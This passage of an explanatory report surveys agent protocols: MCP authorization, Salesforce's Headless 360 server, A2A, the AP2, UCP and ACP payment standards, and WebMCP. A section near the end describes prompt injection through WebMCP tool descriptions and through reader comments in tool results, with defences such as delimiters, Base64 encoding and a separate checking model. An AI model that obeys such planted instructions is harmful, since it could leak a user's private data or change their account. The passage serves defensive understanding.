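| Does the server advertise that it sends `iss`? | Is `iss` in the reply? | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer, and reject a mismatch |
| Yes | No | Reject the reply |
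| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer, and reject a mismatch |
| No | No | Continue |

Authorization servers that neither send `iss` nor advertise it get no protection. The maintainers expect to make the field compulsory in a later version. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that this and the revision's other authorization changes apply long-established OAuth practice. This is reassuring about the design, but developers still have a lot to implement correctly. According to the Model Context Protocol's release announcement, developers already spend more of their integration time on authorization than on anything else.

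### Whether an open protocol means open access

Services can still restrict access through MCP, although people sometimes expect them to be open because the specification is. *MCP is the coming of Web 2.0 2.0* (Dash, 2025) makes the most hopeful case for that openness. Dash had worked with the teams behind the early blogging platforms LiveJournal and Movable Type, when many sites published APIs so that outsiders could combine their data in new ways. His company later built a tool that let people analyse their social network activity, but both the product and the company failed when the networks shut off the APIs the tool depended on.

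Dash hoped that programmers' enthusiasm for AI "might pry open all these other platforms", and not only for language models. He thought the specification was mediocre but didn't consider this a serious problem, since the web also grew on loosely written standards that everyone adopted. He expected developers who had used common protocols to start demanding them. He also objected that MCP does not let users see what a platform does with their data, and thought it did little about its very large security risks. The authorization rules have become much more detailed since he wrote this in May 2025, but his first objection still holds.

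The history Dash wants to reverse is also the best evidence against expecting a protocol to reverse it. *The Second Wave of the API-first Economy*, by Brandur, a software engineer who helped build the API of the hosting company Heroku, describes how three large companies closed or restricted their APIs. Twitter's API was once almost completely open to anyone with a username and password. As the company struggled to earn money, it stopped giving new features full API support, closed access to the complete stream of posts, and eventually locked out other companies' Twitter apps. Facebook released a powerful API in 2010 and restricted it heavily after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which one app collected data on millions of users. Instagram withdrew its public API altogether because, in Brandur's account, it saw no reason to share advertising revenue.

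These companies changed who could get credentials and what the credentials allowed, without needing to change a technical standard. An MCP server gives a service the same options in a more convenient form. Grimnes (2026) notes in *Is MCP a sign of the reopening of the internet?* that Facebook let new users import their friends from MySpace, a rival network, and later made it hard to take the same information out of Facebook. A service may therefore support open access while it is trying to attract users and stop supporting it once it has them.

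An open protocol still helps a customer who changes assistants, because the airline doesn't have to build another connector. But the airline decides whether to accept the new assistant.

Brandur nevertheless expects competition for customers to lead many services to open up again. The first generation of APIs helped other companies build products, some of which competed with the service itself. Agents mostly do what a paying customer could already do in the service's own app. If two banks are otherwise alike and only one lets an agent transfer money, some customers will choose that bank. Grimnes has noticed the same pressure in workplace software, where the lack of an MCP server or something similar is becoming a reason not to buy a product.

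This seems plausible for services that charge their users and have competitors. Brandur expects little from Instagram and TikTok, which depend on advertising, or from companies whose customers can't easily leave. Even where he expects services to offer access, it is narrower than what Dash wanted. His example is Slack, a workplace chat service that allows roughly 50 channel reads or 100 profile reads a minute. That is plenty for one person's agent but far too little for an application that serves many people. A new version of Dash's company would probably hit such a limit, although one person could ask an agent for a similar analysis of their own account.

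The invented airline falls somewhere in the middle. It sells tickets, so it has good reason to let agents search and book, but less reason to help them find the fare that earns it the least. The most likely result of competition may therefore be access that lets agents buy easily but makes it hard for them to compare offers. Many customers would be happy with that, even though it would fall short of an open web.

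### The case for restrictions

Services also have good reasons to limit access. Facebook restricted access after a privacy failure, and a user who approves an app can't properly consent for friends whose data the app also collects. GitHub stayed fairly open but added sign-in and strict rate limits to curb abuse and make its API easier to run. Those limits also made the API harder to use for legitimate heavy users.

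Agents can add to the cost by running more searches than a person would. Someone planning a weekend away might check three dates by hand. An agent could check 30 dates from 5 airports, which makes 150 searches, and the airline would still sell only one ticket. A limit per customer, or a cheaper tool that returns a month of prices at once, would be a reasonable response. The airline also has a stake in safety, since it may have to fix the problem when an agent books the wrong flight or promises a customer a refund that the fare doesn't allow.

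These concerns justify rate limits, sign-in for private data and a confirmation before payment. They are a weaker reason for keeping agents from information the airline already publishes. If the airline is worried about misstated fare rules, it could return the change fee and the refund deadline as separate fields, which leaves the model less to interpret. If the airline's own chatbot compares fares and its MCP server can't, safety is probably not the main reason for the restriction.

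### Salesforce's Headless 360

Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers, sales and support, is a real example of these controls. In April 2026 it introduced Headless 360, which lets agents use its platform's functions through APIs, MCP tools and typed commands. Headless 360 launched with more than 60 MCP tools. Salesforce expects agents to do much of the work that people used to do by clicking through its pages.

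A beta version of a new server followed in July. According to Salesforce's *Announcing the Headless 360 MCP Server Beta* (2026), offering each of the platform's thousands of features as its own tool would have forced the model to read thousands of descriptions before it could act, so the server has four tools. Discover searches a library of skills and API operations and returns a ranked list. Describe explains what a skill needs and the order of its steps. Dispatch runs the skill, and Dispatch Read Only runs skills that don't change anything. The library had about 100 skills at launch, mostly for administrators, and Salesforce was preparing thousands more.

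This saves the model a lot of reading, but it also gives Salesforce more influence over what the agent does, because the model chooses from candidates ranked by Salesforce's search instead of from a full list of tools. The design also makes some outside controls less precise. An employer's gateway that filters by tool name can separate reading data from changing it, but it couldn't distinguish resetting a password from deploying code, because both would use the tool named Dispatch. An assistant that asks for approval by tool has the same problem. Salesforce recommends such approvals, especially for administrators, whose agents could do the most damage.

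Salesforce relies mainly on its existing permissions. The agent connects through a client application with a scope called `mcp_api` and acts as the person who signed in, so it can't see or change anything that person can't. The audit trail also attributes the agent's actions to that person. Reusing these permissions is sensible because companies have already spent years setting them up. But a single scope for the whole server does little to narrow them, and an administrator's agent starts with an administrator's powers. MCP's guidance favors small, specific scopes, which would suggest dividing this one.

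In August, Salesforce (2026) extended Headless 360 across its product range and promised access to "any authorized AI agent", including agents that run in Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor. It also offers a way to show its forms and cards inside assistants that support MCP Apps. The protocol and the choice of assistant are open, as Salesforce says, but the company and its customers' administrators still decide which agents are authorized. Salesforce also warned in the announcement that prices could change.

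The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that Salesforce planned to make companies register outside agents, as a step towards charging for them. In September, Redress Compliance's *Salesforce Headless 360 and the January 2027 Renewal Window* (2026) found no separate price for Headless 360. Costs came through usage credits, extra charges per user and each customer's allowance of API calls. Redress Compliance, a licensing consultancy, warned that charges could follow. It sells advice on such contracts, so it has an interest in making them sound risky, but its warning was borne out fairly quickly. By early December, LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reported that Salesforce's pricing distinguished two types of agent, and that the more autonomous type would use up credits when it used Salesforce's MCP server.

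Salesforce has an understandable reason to charge. It built its business on licences for human users, as Reworked notes, and one agent can work around the clock without such a licence. Still, the charge limits what customers gain from a common protocol. A company that objects to the price can replace Claude with another assistant fairly easily, but the new assistant will still have to go through Salesforce's server to reach the customer records the company keeps in Salesforce.

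## Protocols for agents that deal with other agents and make purchases

Salesforce's server already makes some choices for an outside agent, because its search ranks the available skills. A service that uses Agent2Agent (A2A) goes further by putting its own agent between the caller and the service's tools. The hypothetical airline could offer a booking agent instead of `search_flights`. A customer's assistant would then describe the trip and wait for a recommendation.

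Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM merged a rival protocol into it that August. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the specification reached its first stable version on 12 March 2026 and that the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August. Ghumare warns that guides from 2025, including his own, now get almost every field wrong.

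### How one agent finds another and gives it a job

The airline first publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file that describes its agent, at a fixed address on its website: `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. This card has the eight fields that A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires:

```json
{
  "name": "Example Air booking agent",
  "description": "Finds, books and changes flights with Example Air",
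  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://agents.airline.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "find-flight",
    "name": "Find a flight",
    "description": "Recommends a flight that fits the traveller's needs",
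    "tags": ["flights", "travel"]
  }]
}
```

Other agents read the `skills` field to decide whether to send tasks to the airline, so Ghumare likens the examples a service can include there to product copy. A card can also list sign-in methods and carry a signature that reveals tampering. The airline can show a longer card to callers who have signed in, for example to offer group bookings only to travel agencies.

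An assistant can look for the card at a fixed address on the airline's website, find it in a registry, or already have it in its settings. The fixed address only helps if the assistant knows which website to try. If the customer asks for "a flight to Lisbon" without naming an airline, something else has to determine which airlines' agents the assistant contacts.

To start a job, the assistant sends a message such as "One adult to Lisbon on 12 May, back on the 15th, plans may change". The airline's agent may just reply to a simple question. Otherwise, it opens a task with an identifier. By default, the assistant's request stays open until the task ends or needs something from the customer. That is awkward for a job that takes twenty minutes, so the assistant can ask for an immediate response and follow the task afterwards. It can check the status repeatedly, receive updates over an open connection,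 or give the airline an address to notify. The last two methods work only if they are listed on the card.

If the airline's agent needs to know whether the customer has luggage, it marks the task as requiring input, and the assistant answers under the same task identifier. A separate status covers missing authorization. The task ends when the agent completes it, fails at it, cancels it or rejects it, and the agent may reject it even after starting work. As with an MCP task, a request to cancel might not stop the work. A task that has ended accepts no more messages, so a later change to the trip needs a new task, which can refer to the old one.

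The airline's agent returns its result as an artifact, separate from the messages:

```json
{
  "id": "task-7c2",
  "contextId": "trip-19",
  "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
  "artifacts": [{
    "artifactId": "offer-1",
    "name": "Recommended flight",
    "parts": [{
      "data": { "flight": "EX204", "fare": "Flex", "price_gbp": 119 }
    }]
  }]
}
```

### What the airline's agent need not reveal

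This result doesn't include the agent's reasons for choosing the Flex fare. A2A lets agents work together without sharing their plans, memory or tools, a principle known in the specification as "opaque execution". The airline doesn't have to disclose which model it uses, how many flights the agent considered, or whether the airline told it to favour certain fares. The airline's agent also decides which messages to keep in the task's history, so a careful assistant should save its own copy.

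With the MCP tool, the customer's assistant chose between the two fares without seeing the fare rules. The airline's agent can read those rules, so its recommendation may well be better. But Flex only suits customers who are fairly likely to change their flight. For someone with a 10% chance of doing so, the Light fare would cost £89 + 0.1 × £70 = £96 on average, £23 less than Flex. The assistant would receive the same artifact whether or not Flex was the right choice.

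The assistant also has to tell the airline's agent more about the customer. A tool call might contain only dates and a destination, but a request for advice may reveal that the customer is going to a wedding and can't travel a day later. The airline could use that information to find a suitable flight or to avoid mentioning a discount. The assistant can partly protect the customer by comparing offers from other airlines and asking for every fare as structured data, though the airline's agent may refuse to provide that data.

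Delegation makes more sense when a service relies on knowledge that is hard to turn into a tool. An airline might make exceptions to its refund rules after a bereavement, for example, and a function with fixed inputs would handle such cases badly. The same job can also use both A2A and MCP. The airline's agent may call MCP servers for seat availability and payment without exposing either call to the customer's assistant.

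Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built it into their platforms for creating agents. There is much less sign of it on the public web. Lumar's *A2A agent card* identifies no public website that verifiably publishes a card, although some agents already request the file. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) counts only 5 of 22 AI firms as users. For now, most A2A traffic probably runs within companies or between partners who already know each other, where the customer's weak position matters less.

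### One purchase through the Agent Payments Protocol

When an agent buys something, the shop and the bank need evidence that the customer agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for producing that evidence, and doesn't move money itself. More than 60 firms supported its launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Eco, which makes stablecoin payment software, dates the latest release, version 0.2, to April 2026.

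Suppose the customer of the garden shop asks an assistant to buy a 25-metre hose for under £40. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The assistant finds a hose and assembles an order. The shop returns a checkout document that lists the hose at £32, delivery at £4 and a total of £36. The shop signs the document so that any later change is detectable.
2. The assistant prepares two mandates, which are statements of what the customer authorises. The checkout mandate tells the shop that the assistant may buy this basket. The payment mandate tells the payment companies that it may pay for it. Each contains a hash of the shop's document, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if someone altered the basket.
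3. The customer reviews the basket and the payment on a trusted screen and approves both mandates, which then carry a signature. Ordinary program code has to run this screen, without a language model, because AP2 treats the agent itself as a possible attacker.
4. The assistant sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, for example the company behind the customer's digital wallet. The provider checks the mandate and returns a payment credential for this purchase.
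5. The assistant passes the credential and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks that the mandate matches the document it signed.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.
7. The shop sends the assistant a receipt for the order. The processor sends a receipt for the payment to the assistant and the credential provider, and to the card network if one is involved.

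If the customer later denies ordering the hose, the mandates and receipts show what the customer approved and what each company received. AP2 leaves others to decide who bears the loss and how long to keep the records.

The signature does not have to come from the customer's own credential. The companies that check a mandate may instead rely on a list of trusted agent providers. The evidence then depends partly on trusting the assistant company, and a new assistant must get onto the list before its users can buy anything.

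AP2 also covers purchases made while the customer is away. The customer might say "buy the hose if it drops below £30 this week" and go on holiday. Before leaving, they use the trusted screen to sign limits instead of a finished basket. The limits name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the job allows. When the price falls, the assistant signs the final mandates itself and presents them with the customer's limits. The shop and the credential provider use ordinary code to check that the purchase fits those limits. The assistant may show each of them only the limits it needs to check, which can stop the shop from learning the customer's maximum price and charging exactly that.

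These checks enforce only the limits the assistant writes down. If it writes "hose, at most £30" and leaves out the length, a five-metre hose will pass every check. AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting another set of limits until it has received a rejection for the previous one, because otherwise it could buy several hoses with one approval. A compromised agent might ignore that rule, but the credential provider should be able to notice a second attempt because it sees every payment mandate.

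AP2 adds less when the customer is present. According to its own specification, a traditional online checkout can often replace the signed mandates if the customer approves the final basket anyway.

### Where the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol differ

Two other standards define how an agent searches a catalogue or changes a basket, which AP2 doesn't cover. Google and Shopify launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026, and OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025.

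| Question | AP2 | UCP | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the order? | The shop | The shop, through its own systems | The shop, through its own systems |
| Who holds the payment credential? | The credential provider | A payment service the shop supports, such as Google Pay or Shop Pay | The company that runs the agent, which passes on a single-use token |
| How does the customer's consent leave a record? | Signed mandates | A final confirmation by hand, or AP2 mandates | Approval in the assistant, and limits on the payment token |
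| Who remains the seller? | The shop | The shop | The shop |
| Who keeps the customer data? | Outside its scope, except for limits on what the mandates reveal | The shop keeps the customer relationship, but the assistant company also handles the purchase | The shop needs the order details, and the assistant company has the conversation and the saved card |

In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shop publishes a profile at a fixed address, much like an Agent Card. The shop picks the version and features from those that both sides support (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026). The protocol's *Checkout Capability* requires the customer to complete the order by hand on a trusted screen, unless both sides support the AP2 extension. The shop stays the merchant of record, the party legally responsible for the sale. It can also embed its own checkout page in the assistant, which Google's *Under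 the Hood* promotes as a way to keep a custom checkout.

Google tells shops that they keep "full control" over customer relationships and data, but the shop can't be the only one with the data, because the purchase happens inside Gemini or AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Google can see the questions that led the customer to the product, while the shop may see only the order.

In the ChatGPT version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol's (ACP) *Delegated Payment Spec*, the customer saves a card with OpenAI. OpenAI sends the payment details and limits on their use to the shop's payment processor, which returns a single-use token for the purchase. OpenAI passes the token to the shop, which charges it and remains the merchant of record. The limits prevent the shop from charging more than the customer agreed to. They are probably weaker evidence than a signed mandate in a dispute over which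 product the customer wanted, since the shop would have to rely on OpenAI's account of the approval.

The shop's servers validate each ACP order and decide whether to accept it, as the payments company Worldline explains to its customers. The shop can also refuse particular agents. But adopting the standard doesn't automatically show the shop's products to shoppers. Agentic Commerce Protocol says businesses must apply separately to sell in ChatGPT, and Google has had a waitlist for UCP.

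### What has happened to agent shopping so far

The best-known ACP product, Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, lasted about six months. OpenAI launched it alongside the protocol, first with Etsy and then with a few Shopify merchants. By the time OpenAI retired it in March 2026, only about a dozen Shopify merchants had gone live, according to Eco.

Walmart ran a larger trial, offering about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025. Customers who used it bought roughly a third as often as those who clicked through to Walmart's own site (Albu (2026), in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*), and a senior Walmart official called the experience unsatisfying. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, since people who click through may already be keener to buy, but the gap was large enough that Walmart stopped using Instant Checkout.

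Walmart replaced it with Sparky, its own shopping assistant, which it planned to put inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Customers sign in to their Walmart accounts, share a basket between the two applications, and pay in Walmart's system. Walmart regains control of the checkout and much of the advice, while the conversation still begins in OpenAI's or Google's chatbot.

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI tried again with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. In June, ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026) had reported Visa's plans to let ChatGPT pay for goods. The customer adds a card once, then reviews the items and the total before each purchase and approves them with a security check such as Face ID. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) notes that the approval creates a record of what the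 agent may buy. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

The main difference from Instant Checkout is that the agent can pay through the shop's existing checkout, so the shop doesn't have to build a connection for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) acknowledges that websites still need to avoid blocking such agents by accident, and that fraud systems need to recognise their purchases. Many shops have spent years tuning those systems to stop automated buyers. OpenAI therefore asks shops to support Web Bot Auth, a way for software to sign its requests so that a site can verify where they come from (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). It is also working with several fraud-detection and payment companies. Shops that don't want agents can leave their defences as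 they are, and some retailers have banned agents (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

The Wallet launched only for adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. It is too new to show whether customers prefer this method to the previous one.

UCP has also had a cautious start, and it doesn't yet give ordinary shops a dependable way to sell to agents. Its developers published three stable versions between January and April 2026 and plan to extend it to hotels and food. Salesforce's *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration* names Google as the first live platform generally available to shops that use Salesforce's software. But Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center* says the setup tools are visible only to pilot merchants in the United States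 and cover only products sold there.

### Competition and overlap

A shop could use most of these standards together. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) lists built-in support for MCP, A2A and AP2. An assistant buying the hose could use UCP to assemble the basket, MCP or A2A to carry the messages, and AP2 to prove that the customer approved. *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* describes an earlier AP2 design that carried the mandates inside ordinary A2A messages.

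UCP and ACP compete because both cover the basket and the checkout. FirstPier's *Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)* describes them as parallel standards from competing platforms. ACP lost its most prominent use, Instant Checkout, but its backers kept developing it. PayPal had joined as a payment provider in October 2025, and xpay's *ACP* lists Meta as a maintainer alongside OpenAI and Stripe, and a stable version from April 2026. FirstPier also lists Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity among the assistants that have adopted ACP.

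Few small shops will want to build both, and they may not need to, because companies between the shop and the assistant can do much of the work. The payment processor Adyen supports ACP's payment specification and the Google Pay tokens that come with UCP, and Salesforce says its UCP connection will work with any compatible platform. This makes the rivalry less costly for shops, but it gives them another reason to depend on their software suppliers, who decide which standards to support.

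Both standards also compete with the ordinary checkout page. If agents can safely use that page with a substitute card number, a shop gains little from building them a separate checkout. This works well while the customer approves every purchase, but Steele reports that OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time. Customers who no longer look at each basket will need limits that the shop and the card company can check, and AP2 already defines such limits.

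## Tools published inside ordinary web pages

An agent that pays through a shop's ordinary checkout page still has to work out what each button does. WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, lets the site's developer register functions with the browser, so that an agent in the visitor's browser can call them instead of finding the visible controls. Microsoft engineers published an early version in *Web Model Context API* (Nolan, Walderman and Lee, 2025). Google now develops the proposal with them in a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards.

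WebMCP borrows the idea of a tool from MCP but, despite its name, isn't a version of MCP. It covers only how a page registers tools with the browser, which can then present them to an agent through MCP or in some other way.

### A search tool on an article site

Suppose a subscriber is logged in to a news site that has a search box. The site wants agents to be able to search too. This is a shortened version of an example in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Designing Websites for People and AI Agents with WebMCP*:

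```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "search-articles",
  description: "Find published articles on a topic",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { query: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["query"]
  },
  async execute({ query }) {
    const found = await searchArticles(query);
    showResults(found);
    return { articles: found };
  }
});
```

The page runs this code when it loads. If the subscriber asks for articles about heat pumps in old houses, the agent picks the tool and fills in `query`, much as it would with MCP. The browser passes the query to `execute`, which calls `searchArticles`, the same function the site's search box uses. `execute` then displays the results on the page and returns the same list to the agent.

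The tool belongs only to this page. If the subscriber opens an article, the new page has to register its own tools, which might include one for saving the article but none for searching. The site should also run the same checks on an agent's request as on a person's, because a correctly formatted request can still come from someone who has no right to make it.

A developer can skip most of this code if the site has a standard HTML form. The developer adds a tool name and description to the form, and the browser builds the schema from its fields. By default, the browser fills in the search box, but the subscriber has to press the button. Supporters call this the declarative version of WebMCP and call the earlier JavaScript the imperative version.

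### Compared with a remote MCP server

| Question | WebMCP tool | Remote MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Does the page stay visible to the person? | Usually, and the tool can update it | No, although the host may show a page from the service in a frame |
| Whose login does the agent use? | The visitor's existing session in that browser | An access token issued to the client, if the server requires one |
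| Must the agent have the page open? | Yes | No |
| What can the site withhold? | Any tool, but the agent may still use the rest of the page | Any tool or data, and the agent has no page to fall back on unless it visits the website |

Google distinguishes WebMCP from remote servers by saying that with WebMCP "the agent is a guest on your platform", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. With a remote server, users reach the service from inside the assistant.

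Using the visitor's login saves the site from setting up tokens and scopes, but the news site then can't limit the agent to read-only access while giving the subscriber full access. It also gets no token that identifies the assistant. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on WebMCP, told reviewers that it can't verify whether a person is operating the browser, according to *Incubation* (2026), a log of the review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG).

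Withholding a tool also has less effect here. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) warns developers that WebMCP doesn't stop an agent from using a site's other controls. If the hypothetical airline again left out a tool for fare rules, the agent could still look them up, because it would already be on the website that explains them.

### Shopify, Cloudflare and OpenAI

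WebMCP began appearing in working products in August 2026. Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* announced tools on every shop built with Liquid, the company's template language, with nothing for merchants to install. Search Engine Journal counted ten tools that month. Shopify's *Web MCP tools* now lists 17, including those on the checkout page, and one of them places the order once the buyer has confirmed it. The tools act on the basket the shopper sees. If the shopper changes the basket while the agent is working, the agent's update fails and the tool returns the current basket, so the agent can't accidentally overwrite the shopper's choice.

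In the same month, Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, began previewing a feature that adds ready-made tools to web pages. When a site owner turns it on, Cloudflare inserts one line into each page on its way to the visitor, and that line loads a script that registers the tools. Rowe explains in *Give any website a WebMCP interface* that one set of tools reads information about where images came from, and another republishes the tools of the site's existing MCP server. A site that already has MCP tools can therefore offer them inside its pages with little extra work.

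OpenAI gave people an agent they could use with these sites when it added "site tools" to the browser inside ChatGPT's desktop app on 25 August. An arrow in the address bar lets the user see which tools a page offers and whether those tools can make changes (OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*). If no tool fits the request, ChatGPT may use ordinary browsing instead.

In two of these cases, a company other than the site's owner chose the tools. A Shopify merchant gets Shopify's tools with Shopify's descriptions, and Search Engine Journal found nothing in the documentation about editing descriptions or turning off individual tools. Merchants who use Hydrogen, Shopify's kit for custom storefronts, can turn off the whole set.

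The largest usage figure so far comes from Chrome's public test. Farolino reported in August that developers had registered imperative tools about 172 million times and declarative ones about 20,000 times. This is good evidence that developers prefer the imperative version, but little evidence of how much agents use the tools. Every page registers its tools again when it loads, so with ten tools per page, 17.2 million page views would produce 172 million registrations even if no agent called a tool.

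### The dispute over the standard

WebMCP is still a draft. A W3C Community Group, a forum for early proposals, took it on in September 2025 with ten votes in favour and no objections (W3C (2025)). In June 2026 the group asked for wider reviews of WebMCP's design, privacy and security, and was preparing to move the work to a Working Group, which can produce formal standards (W3C (2026)). Microsoft's documentation of 2 December still lists it under the Community Group. Developers who adopted it early have had to rewrite their code repeatedly. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors (2026)) lists several functions that the editors removed or moved within a few months.

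| Browser | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Public test on websites that sign up, from version 149 |
| Edge | Testing from version 159, through a browser setting or on websites that sign up |
| Firefox | No support yet; Mozilla is negotiating changes to the design |
| Safari | No support; Apple's WebKit team opposes the proposal |

WebKit, the team behind Safari's engine, argues that if a page confuses agents, its markup is flawed. The team wants to fix this in HTML and in ARIA, the labels that screen readers rely on, so that people with disabilities benefit too. It also doubts that a second description in JavaScript would be reliable, since the WebMCP draft offers "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior" (quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*). Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit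 All Users*, wants every change made to the web for agents to follow the same principle.

The proposal's supporters reply that better markup would help an agent understand a page, but the agent would still have to click through it step by step. Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP on Shopify's storefronts, doesn't see how HTML could define in advance every action sites want to offer, such as searching a store's policies. Farolino points out that Apple's own Siri operates Mac apps through a list of declared actions much like WebMCP's, even though Mac apps are known for good accessibility. That is a fair argument against relying on markup alone, but it doesn't address the worry that developers will describe a function to agents and neglect the version for people. WebMCP's declarative option makes such neglect harder because the tool is also the form that people see and use.

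The TAG has so far published only an interim comment, dated 26 October, in which it acknowledged that agents can be slow and brittle without such tools and listed concerns to address before WebMCP ships. Some members want the declarative version finished first. The group also suggested renaming WebMCP, perhaps to just "Tools", to avoid confusion with MCP.

### Hostile text in tools and results

Google (2026) warns agent developers that WebMCP can carry prompt injection in two ways. A malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name, description or inputs. An honest site can also pass on hostile text when a tool's results include content that other people wrote.

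If the news site's search tool returns reader comments along with the articles, a commenter could write instructions for agents. Even with the tool working as described, those instructions would reach an agent acting in the subscriber's logged-in account, and might lead it to reveal private information or change something in the account. WebMCP didn't create this risk, since agents that read the page itself can encounter the same comment.

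Google's firmest safeguards run in ordinary code. The agent should reject overlong results, visit only websites that the task requires, and ask the user before it changes anything. Limiting the websites makes it harder for a comment to get the agent to send the subscriber's data elsewhere. The user's confirmation is also needed because the agent could still take harmful actions on the news site itself.

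Other safeguards depend on a model. The agent's developer can put markers around untrusted text and tell the model to treat it as data, but an attacker who guesses the closing marker may be able to make text appear to be outside the markers. Encoding the untrusted text in Base64, which uses only letters, digits and symbols, prevents this but makes the text about a third longer. The model still has to decode and read the text, so it could follow any instructions there. Google also recommends using a separate model to compare each planned call with the user's request, usually without seeing the untrusted text. Google accepts that none of these safeguards can guarantee safety inside a language model.

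Google (2026) recommends that site owners label their tools with hints. The news site should mark its search tool as returning untrusted content. It should mark a tool that cancels a subscription as consequential so that the browser or agent can ask for confirmation. Each result should be shorter than about 1,500 characters. Other websites can't use a page's tools by default, and the site should make exceptions only for those it trusts with the reader's data.

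The hints help against a hostile commenter but much less against a hostile site, which can label a tool that changes data as read-only. Google tells agents to assume a tool changes something unless its description or hints clearly say otherwise, so a dishonest label would get past this rule. OpenAI's approach looks safer on this point. Before every call, ChatGPT reviews the tool and the information the tool would receive, and nothing in a tool's text can authorise a purchase or the sharing of personal data.

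### NLWeb

NLWeb, which Microsoft introduced in May 2025, lets a site answer questions in ordinary language. The site loads data it already publishes, such as article feeds or product listings, into a searchable database, and a language model uses that data to write the answers. People can type questions into a box on the site, and agents can send the same questions through MCP, since every NLWeb installation is also an MCP server.

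The news site could use NLWeb to answer "Which of your articles cover the cost of heat pumps in old houses?" with a short list and links. The agent doesn't need to open a page, and the site chooses the model and the material it draws on. But the site has to run the system, and the subscriber may never follow the links. Shopify's `ask_business` tool similarly uses a store's own policies to answer questions about returns or delivery, but from inside the page.

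### Whether the page survives

WebMCP gives sites a reason to keep their pages, because its tools exist only on a page. Rowe presents it as an alternative to crawlers that copy a site's content and send few visitors back. A subscriber who searches a news site through an agent still has the site on screen, with its design and advertising, and can read the article there.

The page has to be open in a browser, but nobody has to look at it. Google (2026) designed WebMCP mainly for a person and an agent working together. Cloudflare made the tools available in a browser that runs in the cloud (*Browser Run adds WebMCP support*, 2026), where Rowe says they behave the same way. Farolino has suggested that WebMCP could later run tools in the background. One of Shopify's tools already gives the agent what it needs to continue a purchase away from the page, through the Universal Commerce Protocol. The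 TAG fears that this could lead to a "web for agents", with sites that people can no longer use in the normal way. Microsoft tells developers to keep their normal controls, but the proposal doesn't require them to.

The available measurements cover speed and token use. Idan Levin, whose company ran a public benchmark, told the TAG that agents working through the page used roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, as agents with WebMCP tools, and took 4 to 5 times as long. Supporters of WebMCP produced these results, but a saving is believable, since one call can replace many rounds of looking and clicking. The saving gives assistant companies a strong reason to prefer tools. The results don't show whether sites will maintain their pages once agents stop using the buttons, and the TAG gave no example of a site that had let its page decline. In August, Search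 Engine Journal found no published figures for completed tasks or sales.

The answer will probably depend on what people come to a site for. Someone choosing a sofa wants to see it, and WebMCP suits that well because the shopper and the agent share the page. There is little reason to look at a page when reordering printer ink, so for such purchases WebMCP may only be a temporary step before sites move to a remote server.

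## The power of the companies that run the assistants

A shop that runs its own MCP server decides what the server's tools do, but the assistant company has more say over who will use them. MCP allows any host to connect to any server but doesn't require any host to do so. The assistant company has already decided whether to offer the garden shop's server before the customer types "find me a hose for under £40".

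France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined this position in *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), an opinion on competition among AI agents. The opinion draws on hearings and about 40 responses to a public consultation. It makes no finding that any company has broken competition law. Many of the complaints in it come from retailers and rival developers with a stake in the outcome.

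### From the directory to the answer

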